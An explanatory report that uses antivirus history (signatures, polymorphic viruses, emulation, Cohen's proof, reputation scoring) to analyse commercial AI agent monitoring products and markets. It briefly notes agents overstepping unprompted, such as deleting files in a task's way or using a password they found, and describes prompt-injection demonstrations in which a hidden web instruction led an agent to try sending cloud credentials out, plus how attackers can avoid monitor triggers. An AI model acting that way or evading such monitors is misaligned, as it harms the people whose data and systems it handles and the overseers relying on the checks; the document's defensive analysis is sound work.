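# Lessons from the antivirus industry for commercial AI agent monitoring

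## How antivirus products and AI agent monitors work

Antivirus software looks for malicious software, or malware, on a computer and blocks or removes it. Companies have bought it from specialist vendors since the late 1980s. An AI agent monitor watches AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages, and it raises an alert or blocks the action when something looks harmful. Several security vendors now sell both products. Both need deep access to a customer's systems, and both have to classify activity that nobody has classified in advance, so they sometimes make errors. Antivirus vendors have dealt with the resulting problems for nearly four decades, and some of their experience probably applies to agent monitors.

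### How antivirus software finds malware

*The evolution of technologies used to detect malicious code* (Securelist, 2007), by Alisa Shevchenko, a malware analyst at the antivirus company Kaspersky, divides every detection product into a part that collects data and a part that turns the data into a verdict. The first part might read a file as a string of bytes, run the program inside a simulated computer, or record what running programs do to the operating system. The second might look for an exact match with a known sample, make a looser comparison that yields a probability, or add up many suspicious features, each with its own weight.

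Signature detection pairs file bytes with an exact comparison, which is the simplest combination. A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a byte sequence, that identifies something already known to be harmful. Y-Security's *M1049 Antivirus/Antimalware* gives the example of a file from the Emotet malware family. The file's fingerprint matches an entry in the vendor's database, and the antivirus product moves the file into quarantine, where it cannot run. Shevchenko called this the oldest and most reliable method, but a vendor can only write a signature for malware that somebody has already caught. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, published in 2013 by the US standards agency NIST, says that products relying mainly on signatures cannot keep up once attackers can send a different version to every victim. Polymorphic viruses, whose visible code differs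 in every copy while the function stays the same, had already forced vendors to examine more than that code.

Heuristic detection looks for features that malware tends to have, without needing an exact match. A heuristic might flag a newly downloaded program that tries to change several critical system files, even if no vendor has seen that program before. Behavioral detection judges a program by what it does instead of what it looks like. If a free photo editor starts rewriting every document in a user's folders, that is reason enough to stop it, even though its file may match nothing in any database. The two terms overlap, and Shevchenko complained that vendors used "behavioral" for almost anything. Roughly, "heuristic" describes how a product decides and "behavioral" describes the evidence it uses, so a product can apply heuristics to behavior.

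A program's behavior is much harder to disguise than its file. But the program has to be running before its behavior can be judged, so it may do some damage before it is detected.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless file, action or session that a product flags as harmful, such as a payroll program that antivirus software quarantines. A missed detection is a harmful one that the product fails to flag, such as a new virus that arrives before the vendor releases a signature for it.

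Missed malware and false alarms trade off against each other. A long, exact signature matches one piece of malware and nothing else. Shevchenko argued in her Securelist article that the more programs a detection rule is meant to cover, the vaguer it becomes and the more innocent programs it flags, and that somebody then has to correct the mistakes by hand.

How much of a problem false alarms are depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are harmful. Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner that catches 99% of malware and wrongly flags one clean file in a thousand will raise 99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only about one alert in eleven is correct, even though the scanner's error rates are low.

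A customer can limit the damage by setting the product to warn rather than block. NIST describes this choice for application whitelisting, a control that allows only listed programs to run. In enforcement mode, it blocks every program not on the list, including harmless ones that somebody forgot to add. In audit mode, it only logs them. NIST advises organizations to consider starting in audit mode to find out what the list is missing.

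Endpoint detection and response (EDR) grew out of the same problem. An endpoint is a device on a network, such as a laptop, phone or server, and EDR software records activity there, flags suspicious sequences and helps analysts respond. The US government ordered its agencies to adopt EDR in the memorandum *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021). The memorandum defines EDR as combining continuous monitoring of endpoints with rule-based automated responses, and it lists polymorphic malware among the threats that call for the extra visibility. For example, an employee might open an email attachment, after which the word processor starts a command line that downloads a file from an address nobody in the company has used before. Each event might be innocent by itself, but EDR records them together in order, so an analyst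 can see that the download followed from the attachment.

All of this software adds to a customer's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can reach a system. NIST warned that an antivirus product might itself contain an exploitable flaw, and suggested partly for that reason that organizations use different products on different key machines.

### An AI agent and its session trace

A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent works in a loop until it completes the task or stops without finishing. In each pass, according to Dilmegani's *AI Agent Tools*, the agent reads the context, picks a tool, acts, and checks the result before choosing the next step.

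Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges tax twice. The agent reads the bug report, searches the code for the tax calculation, opens two files and runs the existing tests, one of which fails. It edits a line, reruns the tests, which now pass, and writes a short summary for the developer. The session trace records all of this in order: the request, each file and web page the agent read, each command with its output, and the closing message. Even a small task can produce dozens of entries, nearly all of them routine.

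*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration of such a session going wrong, staged by CrowdStrike, a US company best known for its EDR product Falcon. An engineer's agent followed a link to a discussion of a software bug. Somebody had hidden an instruction there telling the agent to load a "skill" (a packaged set of instructions that extends what an agent can do) and to send the engineer's cloud credentials to an outsider. Hiding instructions in content an agent reads in order to redirect it is called prompt injection. CrowdStrike's software blocked the transfer, and a search then found 12 agents that had used the same skill. With a full trace, an investigator could work back from the blocked transfer to the page containing the hidden instruction, rather than seeing only an attempted theft by a program the engineer had started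 on purpose.

Many companies apparently lack such a record. The figure in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) comes from a report by Palo Alto Networks, which sells agent security products and so benefits from a large number. The true share is probably not small, though, because most of these deployments are so new.

A trace also has limits as evidence. In a second CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus reported, the agent installed a plugin from a public collection, and the plugin stole credentials every time the agent called a tool. Nobody had manipulated the model. A monitor that checked only the model's input and output text would have missed the theft, because it happened in other software on the same machine. CrowdStrike staged these examples and chose them to favor its product, but the gap they show between what an agent was told and what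 the computer did is real.

### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor on the computer works much like EDR. It records the processes that an agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes, regardless of what the agent reports about its own work. Security products often send this activity data, called telemetry, to their vendors. Some collect it from the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. These monitors don't cover every agent, because employees also build some inside web-based business software, such as customer databases and project trackers. Those agents run on someone else's servers, often with an employee's credentials. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reported that they get past endpoint controls.

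A gateway is a server that an agent's calls to models and tools pass through, so a company can log or block them there. One commercial gateway, APERION Smartflow, applies a company's policy to every prompt, response and tool call, and can hold a risky action until a person approves it, according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, an online directory page that takes its facts mainly from vendors. A gateway can cover agents on many machines, but it cannot log or block traffic that takes another route, or what a command does after it reaches the computer.

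The third position is inside the agent's own software. Some agent makers provide hooks, which are points in the program where outside code can inspect an action before it runs. HOL Guard pauses a coding agent before it runs a shell command or reads a secret, and asks the developer to approve or refuse. Agentmetry, described in Agent Security Index's *Agentmetry*, records tool events through hooks, flags risky sequences and can be set to block them. Hooks give a monitor context that an endpoint sensor lacks, such as which request led to which command. However, the monitoring vendor depends on the agent's maker to provide them.

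Finally, a monitor can read logs afterward. Deckard, a free scanner from the company Arthur, searches network logs, cloud platforms and other records for agents that a company did not know it had, without changing the systems it scans. Other products search finished session traces for sequences that suggest an attack. Reading logs is the least likely of these arrangements to break anything, because the monitor takes no part in the work, but it also cannot stop anything. NIST made the same point about audit mode, which helps establish which machines malware reached but cannot keep it out.

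Vendors tend to recommend monitoring agents from where their products already run. CrowdStrike, which has sensors on a great many endpoints, called the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility" when it announced its agent monitor, Falcon Guardian (CrowdStrike, 2026). The same announcement also promised a gateway. A large customer will probably end up with several of these arrangements and have to reconcile their reports.

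### Where the harm comes from

Malware authors want to get past antivirus scanners, and can usually obtain a copy of the scanner to practice on. Malicious files have no legitimate use, so the customer loses nothing when the scanner correctly identifies and deletes one.

Agent monitors face a wider mix of problems than antivirus products do. An outsider may redirect an agent through prompt injection or plant a malicious plugin for it to install. These attacks are the most similar to those antivirus products face, because the adversary can study the defenses and adapt.

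The source may also be a careless user, who connects an agent to more data than the task needs or installs one that the company never approved. Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026*, noted that disclosures of "rogue" agents drew much of the security industry's attention during the year, while many businesses still struggled with the routine problem of not knowing how their employees used AI. Because careless users aren't trying to evade anything, an inventory of the agents in use and sensible permissions might deal with most of these cases without sophisticated detection.

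An agent can also overstep when nobody has attacked it or asked it to. It might delete files that were in the way of a task, or use a password it found because the password worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, ranks misaligned agent actions chief among the new security challenges that agents bring, and says existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for them. Antivirus history has no close equivalent, because ordinary software has bugs but does not look for a workaround when something blocks it.

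When an agent opens a file of credentials, it may be following an injected instruction, doing what a hurried developer asked, or improvising, and the log entry can be the same in each case. The right response is to hunt for the attacker in the first case, talk to the developer in the second, and restrict the agent in the third. There is often no bad file to delete, because the agent is a program that the company wants to keep, so the verdict has to be about a session or one step in it. Signatures still have some use, such as searching a company's machines for a skill already known to be malicious, but they cannot determine whether an authorized agent should have opened a particular file.

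### The market in late 2026

Agent Security Index listed 102 agent security tools on November 20, 2026. The largest group was 23 platforms that discover agents, watch what they do at runtime and enforce policy. The directory also covers guardrails (filters that check text going into or out of a model), gateways and scanners, identity systems, logging tools, and services that attack agents to find weaknesses. Four weeks earlier, it listed 83 tools. Some of the additions were established products, so part of the growth came from listing tools that already existed.

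The number of vendors depends heavily on which companies are included. In October, Prompt Security, a vendor owned by the security company SentinelOne, counted 457 companies in AI security as a whole and classed 143 of them as older security vendors that had repositioned themselves.

Ownership of AI agent security tools is changing fast. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) recorded acquisitions for 23 of 83 tools, 14 of them dated 2026. The November count was 28 of 102, but it used the looser label "acquired or parent-owned". Acquired products can be replaced or discontinued. Lakera Guard became Check Point AI Guardrails. Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI, the parent of the open-source filter LLM Guard, which is no longer maintained.

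In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole predicted that stand-alone detection of prompt injection would become part of gateways and the model providers' own guardrails. The products Care expects to last are those that decide, while an agent is running, what it may do and on whose behalf, much as fraud systems approve or refuse a card payment at the moment of sale.

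Buyers of agent monitors have little public information about price or performance. Of the 62 tools in the October data that were not purely open source, 38 had no published price that the directory could verify. Among runtime platforms, 9 of 12 had none. A few vendors do publish prices. Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* lists Ultra Security at $1 per thousand agent actions and Knostic's team plan at $15 per user per month. Performance is even harder to compare. The directory plans laboratory tests but had no results for any product in November. In 2007, Shevchenko could advise antivirus buyers to consult independent test results, but buyers of agent monitors mostly have to rely on vendors' claims.

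### Falcon Guardian

CrowdStrike introduced Falcon Guardian on September 1, 2026, as an extension of the sensor its EDR customers already run. The company says the product finds agents on a customer's computers, controls which kinds may run, and detects attacks on them. Its central feature, according to CrowdStrike (2026), is linking an agent's session to the endpoint record, so that an analyst can trace events from the user's prompt through each tool call to what happened on the machine. Hooks inside supported agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, also let it enforce policy before an action runs.

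The gateway was in pre-beta at launch and became generally available on November 3, along with a "kill switch" that cuts off access to chosen AI models or providers. In late November, CrowdStrike's product page still marked several features as "coming soon," including a kill switch for one type of agent at a time and behavioral baselines, which would flag an agent that departed from its usual behavior. CrowdStrike also sells a service in which its analysts assess an agent's intent and separate legitimate activity from malicious activity, which suggests that the software does not resolve the hard cases on its own.

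According to Columbus, CrowdStrike said at the launch that an unnamed Fortune 500 customer had turned on agent discovery in August and found 18,000 active agents, having approved 300. The figure comes from a vendor's sales keynote, and CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were running without the customer's knowledge. The agents identified included popular coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, so the total may count many installations of a few familiar products, which would be less alarming than thousands of unknown programs.

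Even so, in a fleet of that size, a small error rate can produce many false alarms. If each agent ran ten sessions a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless session in a thousand would produce about 180 false alarms daily. Blocking agents would be riskier than flagging them. Guardian's control over which agents may run is a form of application whitelisting, and a company that enforced a list of 300 approved agents on its first day could have stopped thousands of others that employees were using for ordinary work.

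## Polymorphic viruses and the emulator that caught them

Antivirus vendors could keep both missed viruses and false alarms low as long as every copy of a virus looked the same. During the 1990s, virus writers began writing viruses whose copies differed from one another. *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes what followed as a series of moves and countermoves. Carey Nachenberg, an engineer at Symantec's antivirus research center, worked on several of the countermoves.

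The number of viruses was also growing quickly. *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, part of a history by the antivirus company Dr. Solomon Software, puts the total at 200 to 300 in December 1990 and 1,000 a year later. By November 1996, according to Nachenberg, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 for DOS, then the usual operating system on PCs. Any method that needed days of expert work for each virus would fall behind.

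### From whole files to the entry point

The first file viruses attached exact copies of themselves to other programs. To write a signature for a new one, a researcher looked for a sequence of instructions unique to the virus and present in every infected file. The scanner then searched every program on the disk, from beginning to end, for every signature it had. This worked well, but it was slow on PCs whose processors ran at 4.77 megahertz, and each new signature made it slower.

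Vendors saved time by searching only the parts of a file where viruses were likely to be. Nearly all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the infected program, so a scanner could catch the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file.

Entry-point scanning narrowed the search further. The entry point is the first instruction a computer executes when it runs a program. To guarantee that they would run, most viruses either put themselves there or replaced that instruction with a jump to their own code. Nachenberg compares an infected program to a notepad with numbered steps for sending a fax, where step 1 tells the reader to skip to step 6, the start of the virus. An entry-point scanner follows the jump and searches only the place where it lands.

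These shortcuts depended on virus writers continuing to use the same places. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, another part of the Dr. Solomon history, a virus called Commander Bomber ended that predictability in 1992. Antivirus developers then had to go back to scanning whole files or find a cleverer way to locate the virus.

### Encrypted viruses and short signatures

Virus writers had meanwhile started to encrypt their viruses. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short decryption routine. When somebody runs the infected program, the routine unscrambles the body in memory and runs it. Most of these viruses used a new key for each infection, so the scrambled body looked different in every file, and a signature taken from one copy of it didn't match the others.

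The decryption routine still looked the same in every copy, so vendors took their signatures from that instead. But these routines were short, and many had little more than 10 to 15 distinct bytes. Nachenberg reports that shorter signatures made false positives, which Nachenberg calls "false identification", more likely. They also made misidentification more likely, in which the program was infected but the scanner named the wrong virus.

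Longer byte sequences are less likely to turn up in a clean program by accident. A byte can take 256 values, so in random data a particular two-byte sequence appears about once in every 65,536 positions, and a clean 100-kilobyte program would probably contain it. A particular ten-byte sequence would appear about once in a trillion trillion positions. Accidental matches are more common in real programs than this calculation suggests, because programmers reuse the same instructions. For example, a loop that reads a byte, changes it and writes it back could belong to a virus or to a program unpacking its own compressed data.

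A false identification wasted the customer's time and money, because somebody had to find out whether the infection was real. The harm could be far greater if the product disabled the file, as McAfee's did in April 2010.

Vendors reduced these errors with a second check called x-raying. When a scanner found a suspicious decryption routine, it tried to undo several simple encryption schemes that the virus might have used. If a known virus body appeared, the scanner could report the infection with confidence and give the right name. This often worked because many virus writers had chosen weak encryption, and by 1997 Nachenberg considered ordinary encrypted viruses easy to detect.

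### The first polymorphic viruses

A polymorphic virus also changes its decryption routine. A part of the virus called the mutation engine produces a new version for each infected file, which does the same job with different instructions. The engine can't make these changes at random, because most of the resulting copies would crash and alert the user. Nachenberg wrote that some engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of working routines. Every copy decrypts to the same virus body, but that body stays encrypted until the virus runs.

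The earliest examples date from 1990. That March, Virus Bulletin (1990), a British newsletter for antivirus specialists, published Fridrik Skulason's analysis of a virus called 1260. Skulason found that the longest byte sequence common to all infected files was three bytes, too short to use as a search pattern. Kaspersky's *Year 1990* also counts 1260 and its relatives, all written by Mark Washburn, as the first polymorphic viruses.

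The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) named Flip, which appeared in July 1990, as the first polymorphic virus, but Virus Bulletin had described a virus called 1260 four months before Flip appeared. The sources may disagree partly because they differ on what counts as an appearance. Kaspersky's *Changing threats, changing solutions* treats the viruses of 1990 as proofs of concept and says that polymorphic code reached ordinary users in April 1991, with Tequila.

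Washburn's viruses exposed how little research some vendors did. Detecting them took an algorithm that applied a series of logical tests to a file, and *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, also from the Dr. Solomon history, says that many vendors could not write one. They had been taking search strings from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product. Two years later, many products still missed these viruses. The algorithms also raised more false alarms than a 24-byte signature did, because they had to accept so many possible forms. The history comes from a competitor of those vendors, but its point about false alarms agrees with Nachenberg's account.

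Nachenberg describes similar hand-written detection programs for later polymorphic viruses. Each took a trained researcher days or months to write, slowed the scanner, and tended to mistake legitimate programs for viruses.

A vendor could also use integrity checking, which didn't require knowing what a virus looked like. The product recorded a fingerprint of every program on a clean computer and later looked for changes. Polymorphism didn't help a virus evade this check, because the virus still had to alter a program to infect it. But software updates altered programs too. *Dynamic heuristic method for detecting computer viruses*, a Symantec patent filed in 1997, points out that the product often had to ask the user whether a change was legitimate, and many users couldn't tell. Integrity checking also offered no protection if the computer was already infected when the product took the fingerprints.

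### The Mutation Engine and the last few percent

In January 1992, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that other people could attach to their viruses to make them polymorphic. The Dr. Solomon history and the Christian Science Monitor differ on which virus used it first, but both say it appeared that month.

Some vendors quickly shipped detectors that found between 90% and 99% of infected files, then released versions meant to find every one. Others did nothing for a while. Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, tested scanners against the engine. Ször and Ferrie's *Hunting for Metamorphic* (2001) reports that most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%.

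Virus Bulletin (1992) reported in September that researchers disagreed about whether a scanner had to find every copy of a polymorphic virus. One group argued that it did, because a single missed file could reinfect the whole computer. The other group thought 99% or even less was enough, since an owner who saw a few detections would know to delete every program and reinstall from clean disks.

The second view depended on owners doing that. Suppose instead that a virus has infected all 1,000 programs on a computer and the scanner misses 10% of new infections. The owner restores the 900 files that the scanner found, and the 100 that it missed infect them again. The scanner misses 90 of the new infections, so 190 files now carry copies it cannot detect. After 20 rounds, about 880 files do. Ször and Ferrie warned that this could end with a computer on which every program is infected and the scanner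 reports nothing.

To test whether F-PROT found every copy, Skulason, who wrote the scanner and was also Virus Bulletin's technical editor, used the engine to generate slightly more than a million files overnight. F-PROT detected all of them. Virus Bulletin acknowledged that this did not guarantee detection, since the engine could produce billions of forms. If the samples were representative, a perfect score on a million files means that the true miss rate is very likely below three in a million. That could still leave thousands of undetected forms among the billions, but an ordinary PC had so few programs that the scanner was unlikely to miss an infected one.

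Far fewer viruses used the Mutation Engine than expected. The Dr. Solomon history counts only a dozen or two. Virus writers noticed that once a scanner could recognize the engine's work in one virus, it could recognize it in nearly all of them. Of the 35 virus incidents reported to Virus Bulletin in Britain in July 1992, none involved the Mutation Engine viruses that the newsletter named. Nine involved viruses that the Christian Science Monitor had listed as polymorphic, and seven of those nine involved a single virus called Spanish Telecom. Polymorphic viruses were therefore already a practical problem by then, but not because of the most famous tool for making them.

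### Generic decryption

Vendors still needed a method that did not require a new detection program for every engine. In the two years before Nachenberg's article, several had adopted generic decryption. It has three parts: an emulator, which imitates a computer's processor and memory in software; a signature scanner; and a control module, which determines how long to keep going. A scan works like this:

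1. The product loads the suspect program into the emulator and starts it at its entry point. The program runs as it would on a real computer, but cannot touch the real files or memory.
2. If the program is infected, the first instructions usually belong to the virus's decryption routine or lead to it. The routine runs and decrypts the virus body inside the emulator's memory.
3. At regular intervals, the signature scanner searches the parts of that memory that the program has changed.
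4. If it finds a signature, the product reports the virus by name. Otherwise the emulation continues until the control module stops it.

The method worked because a virus has to decrypt its body to run. However complicated the encryption, the virus carries everything needed to undo it, and the emulator lets it do so. The scanner then has an unchanging body to search. It can again use a long signature, which reduces the risk of false identification, and it can tell related viruses apart.

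Nachenberg wrote that generic decryption also let researchers add detection for "the majority" of new polymorphic viruses in minutes or hours, instead of days or months. By his account, virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine. He worked for a company that sold the technology, but the saving is plausible because a researcher could take a signature from the decrypted body without understanding the engine.

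That dependence on a fixed body is the method's main weakness. Ször and Ferrie's paper concerns metamorphic viruses, which rewrite the body itself and so leave much less for a signature to match. Other attackers later generated variants on their own servers, where vendors could not examine the engine that produced them. Agent monitors start from a worse position than antivirus vendors did in 1997. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page can reword it in countless ways without changing its effect on an agent, and there is no original text underneath for a monitor to recover.

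Nachenberg acknowledged that generic decryption was "no panacea." Some polymorphic viruses escaped it altogether and were probably no harder to write than the ones it caught. For example, a virus might rely on quirks of an older processor that the emulator did not imitate. Emulating every file once for each of about 20 processor types would have made the product unusably slow. Vendors instead wrote individual detection programs for these viruses, which was practical only while there were few such viruses.

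### How long to emulate a clean file

The control module was probably the hardest part to design. Most users have no infected files, so the emulator spends nearly all its time on clean programs, and the module has to decide when to give up on each one. If every file were infected, it could simply continue until a virus appeared.

Nachenberg writes that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but a full scan of a computer with 10,000 programs would take nearly 35 days. Stopping after 15 instructions, he adds, would be very fast but would miss viruses whose decryption routines begin with instructions that do nothing useful. Virus writers added this padding to disguise the routine, and it could also run past the point where the emulator stopped.

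Early control modules looked for cues to decide when to stop the emulator. *Polymorphic virus detection module*, a patent by Nachenberg, explains that some instruction sequences were common in decryption routines and suggested that the emulator should continue, while others were rare there and suggested that it should stop. Virus writers learned the stop cues and deliberately put them into their decryption routines. Vendors could change the cues, but a change that caught one virus could cause the product to miss another, so they had to retest against all the older viruses each time.

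The patent replaces general cues with a profile of each known polymorphic virus, listing the types of instruction that its decryption routines use. The product starts with every known polymorphic virus as a candidate. Whenever the emulated program executes an instruction that a candidate's routines never use, the product crosses that candidate off. Once no candidates remain, either the file is clean or a virus has finished decrypting itself and begun to run its body, so the product does a final scan and stops. A limit of 1.5 million instructions prevents it from getting stuck.

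Some profiles helped much more than others. One virus, Everfire, used only 8 of 256 basic instruction types, so the emulator could quickly rule it out in almost any ordinary program. An engine called DSCE used 190, so ruling it out could take much longer.

Nachenberg tested the design on six mutation engines and twelve other polymorphic viruses. For each, he built a profile from 100 infected files and tested the product on another 100, all of which it detected. This was a fair test of whether 100 samples are enough to describe an engine. It does not show how well the product would do against an engine that nobody had profiled, which is the harder problem for a customer.

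The 1997 patent on dynamic heuristics instead divided the emulation into stages. After 384 instructions, the product checked whether the program had overwritten at least 24 bytes in a way that looked like decryption. If not, the product ended the decryption stage; otherwise, it allowed up to about 30,000 instructions for decryption. Most clean files therefore used little of the time available for decryption.

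The method in this patent was also meant to detect viruses that had no signature yet, by watching what they did in the emulator. This is harder than waiting for a known virus body to appear, because a virus may infect files only on certain dates or if it finds a file of the right size. If those conditions do not hold during the scan, the emulator records nothing suspicious. To address this, the emulator would then run every substantial section of the suspicious code at least once, including sections that the program would have skipped.

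Agent monitoring has a similar budget constraint. A company could have a capable AI model read every session trace in full, but most of the money would go to reviewing harmless work. The obvious answer is to run a cheap check first and look more closely at whatever seems odd. This has the same weakness as the cues did, because an attacker who learns what triggers the closer look can try to avoid it.

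### What Cohen proved

Nachenberg compared the control module's task to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every possible program. In a review of such results in malware analysis, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list detecting viruses and detecting programs that unpack themselves among the problems that no algorithm can solve in general.

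Fred Cohen had shown that a perfect virus detector is impossible before commercial antivirus software was common. He argued by contradiction in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) and later published the work in the journal *Computers & Security* (Cohen, 1987). A virus here is a program that infects other programs. Suppose somebody has written a detector that can always tell correctly whether a program is a virus. Because the detector is itself a program, another programmer can copy it into a new program that runs the detector on its own code and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the answer is "virus," the new program infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus," it infects other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

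Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can always tell whether two programs are versions of the same evolving virus. Generic decryption is consistent with this result. It handles the many cases in which the versions are identical after decrypting themselves, and it stops working on the rest when its time runs out.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans uses a proof by Turing to reach Cohen's main conclusion, that perfect virus detection is impossible. Evans takes an arbitrary program, redirects its changes to temporary copies of files so that it cannot infect anything, and adds instructions at the end that do infect a file. The combined program behaves as a virus only if the original part eventually stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

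The proof rules out a detector that always finishes and is right about every possible program. It does not establish how often a detector will be wrong about the programs people actually have. As Evans notes, a detector could be correct nearly all of the time. It could even avoid one kind of error completely, since a product that never reports a virus has no false positives and a product that reports every file misses no viruses. The contradictory program is also less of a threat than it may sound, because a vendor could block anything that contains a copy of its own detector and accept an occasional false alarm about a harmless program that does.

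Cohen also drew the practical lesson that any given virus can be detected by some scheme, but that some other virus can evade that scheme. For example, if a scanner looks for a certain first line in a program, the virus writer can change that line, and the vendor can then add the new line to the scanner. On this view, a detector that works well today may need replacing next year, which is roughly what Nachenberg's history describes.

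Cohen and Evans disagree about detecting viruses by their behavior. Cohen argued that precise detection by behavior is also impossible, because viruses request the same services from a computer as legitimate programs do. For example, a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into software, fits his definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself, although it may be doing exactly what its user wants. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect product that watches a program run and interrupts it.

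The two positions can be reconciled. A product that intervenes when a program acts does not have to predict what the program will do, so the proof about prediction does not apply to it. It still needs a definition of harmful behavior, and Evans thinks the real difficulty is writing one that does not also cover useful programs. Cohen's compiler illustrates this difficulty, as does an AI agent that opens a file of credentials.

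Because precise detection was out of reach, Cohen suggested accepting some false positives and false negatives. A system could count events that are rare in normal use and raise an alert when the count passes a threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could write a virus that stayed below it, and Cohen expected the two sides to keep adjusting to each other. But a low enough threshold might slow an undetected virus without disrupting legitimate work much.

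## Symantec's turn from signatures to reputation and behavior

Generic decryption let Symantec's researchers add detection for most new polymorphic viruses within hours, which was fast enough when only about ten thousand viruses existed. By 2009, Symantec, the largest antivirus vendor, was creating nearly 8,000 signatures a day and telling customers that signatures were falling behind. Over the next five years, it relied more on a file's reputation, based on who used it, and on a program's behavior. Carey Nachenberg, who had worked on the emulator used in generic decryption, helped develop the reputation method.

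### Millions of signatures a year

Around 1999, according to Krebs on Security (2014), most antivirus companies had a couple of people in a laboratory who took new malware apart and wrote signatures for it. The yearly counts in Symantec's threat report for 2009 are far beyond what such a team could produce by hand:

| Year | New signatures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 113,081 | 310 |
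| 2006 | 167,069 | 458 |
| 2007 | 708,742 | 1,942 |
| 2008 | 1,691,323 | 4,621 |
| 2009 | 2,895,802 | 7,934 |

Just over half of all the signatures Symantec had ever created dated from 2009. The company attributed the growth largely to how lucrative online fraud had become. Toolkits also let people with little experience produce new malware.

These counts measure Symantec's output, and only indirectly the amount of malware. The *Symantec Internet Security Threat Report* by Fossi, Johnson and colleagues (2009) had given somewhat lower figures for most of the same years, including 624,267 new threats for 2007. Fossi, Egan and colleagues (2011) reported more than 286 million malware variants for 2010. This figure isn't comparable to the 2.9 million signatures of 2009, because a variant here is a distinct file, and one signature can match many files. *Reputation-based Security*, a 2010 company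 paper by Ramzan, Seshadri and Nachenberg, says that Symantec received 240 million distinct malicious files in 2009, so the increase in 2010 was about a fifth.

### Malware that changes on the attacker's server

The polymorphic viruses of the 1990s carried their mutation engines, so a vendor that had one infected file also had the engine and could use it to generate test copies.

With server-side polymorphism, the engine that mutates the malware stays on a server the attacker controls, and each victim receives a different file. Cluley's *Server-side polymorphism* points out that antivirus researchers therefore can't examine the engine. They see only the files they happen to collect, and the attacker can change the engine at any time without their knowledge.

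An emulator could still run any file that reached the vendor, and might find familiar code under the encryption. But the scanner needed a signature for the code the emulator uncovered, and attackers were now changing the program's own instructions as well as the encryption around them. The vendor also lost its speed advantage, because an attacker's server could produce new variants automatically, while the vendor still had to obtain a sample, write and test a signature, and send it to customers.

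By the time a signature was released, it was often useless because the variant had no further victims. In *Reputation-based Security*, a 2009 talk with the same title as the later paper, Seshadri, Ramzan and Nachenberg reported that the average variant of the Vundo malware family reached 18 Symantec users. The average for another family, Harakit, was 1.6. Symantec would have sent a signature for a typical Harakit variant to more than a hundred million computers to protect one or two that had probably already been exposed to the malware.

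Symantec also reported that about 57% of the threats its reputation technology stopped in 2009 were singletons, meaning files it had seen only once. This is probably higher than the share among all malware, because the technology mostly checked files that signatures had missed.

Delivering signatures faster helped only a little. Vendors had begun to keep signatures on their own servers, where a customer's computer could look up a file immediately instead of waiting for an update. Seshadri and colleagues called this the old model "very slightly sped up," since the vendor still needed a sample of each threat.

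### Scoring a file by who has it

Symantec launched its alternative in September 2009, after more than three years of development, according to eWeek's *Symantec Norton 2010 Pushes Reputation Technology in Malware Battle*. The company had considered the approach of Amazon, where customers rate what they buy, but most people can't tell whether a program they have downloaded is safe. It therefore inferred the ratings from what people installed:

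1. Participating computers send Symantec an anonymous list of their program files. About 35 million took part in 2009 and more than 75 million by June 2010.
2. Symantec links each file to the computers that have it. It then calculates a score in a way that Seshadri and colleagues compared to Google's PageRank, which rates a web page by the pages that link to it.
3. When a customer downloads a program, the security product looks up its score and allows the file, blocks it, or warns the user that it is unproven.

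The main inputs are the file's age, its prevalence (how many computers have it) and its source. The product also considers any digital signature that identifies the file's publisher. These signatures are unrelated to the patterns in an antivirus database.

Prevalence helped distinguish malicious files from good ones because attackers had made their files rare. The median malicious file was on fewer than 50 participating computers, while the median good file was on hundreds or thousands. Attackers who kept changing a file therefore worsened its reputation, but leaving it unchanged gave the vendor time to write a signature.

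Ramzan and colleagues reported that the system blocked 71.65% of malicious downloads, warned users about 6.22% and let 22.14% through. It blocked 1.15% of good files and warned about 1.02%. The product checked reputation only after its ordinary scan, so the malicious files the system caught were ones the older methods had missed.

Even a false positive rate of about 1% can mean that most blocks are mistakes, because nearly all downloads are harmless. The 2009 talk gave a lower rate, 0.3%, based on about 208,000 lookups for malicious files and 52.6 million for clean ones. At those rates, the system would have blocked about 158,000 malicious downloads and about as many clean ones, so roughly half its blocks would have been mistakes. With the 2010 error rates and the same mix of files, about four in five blocks would have been mistakes.

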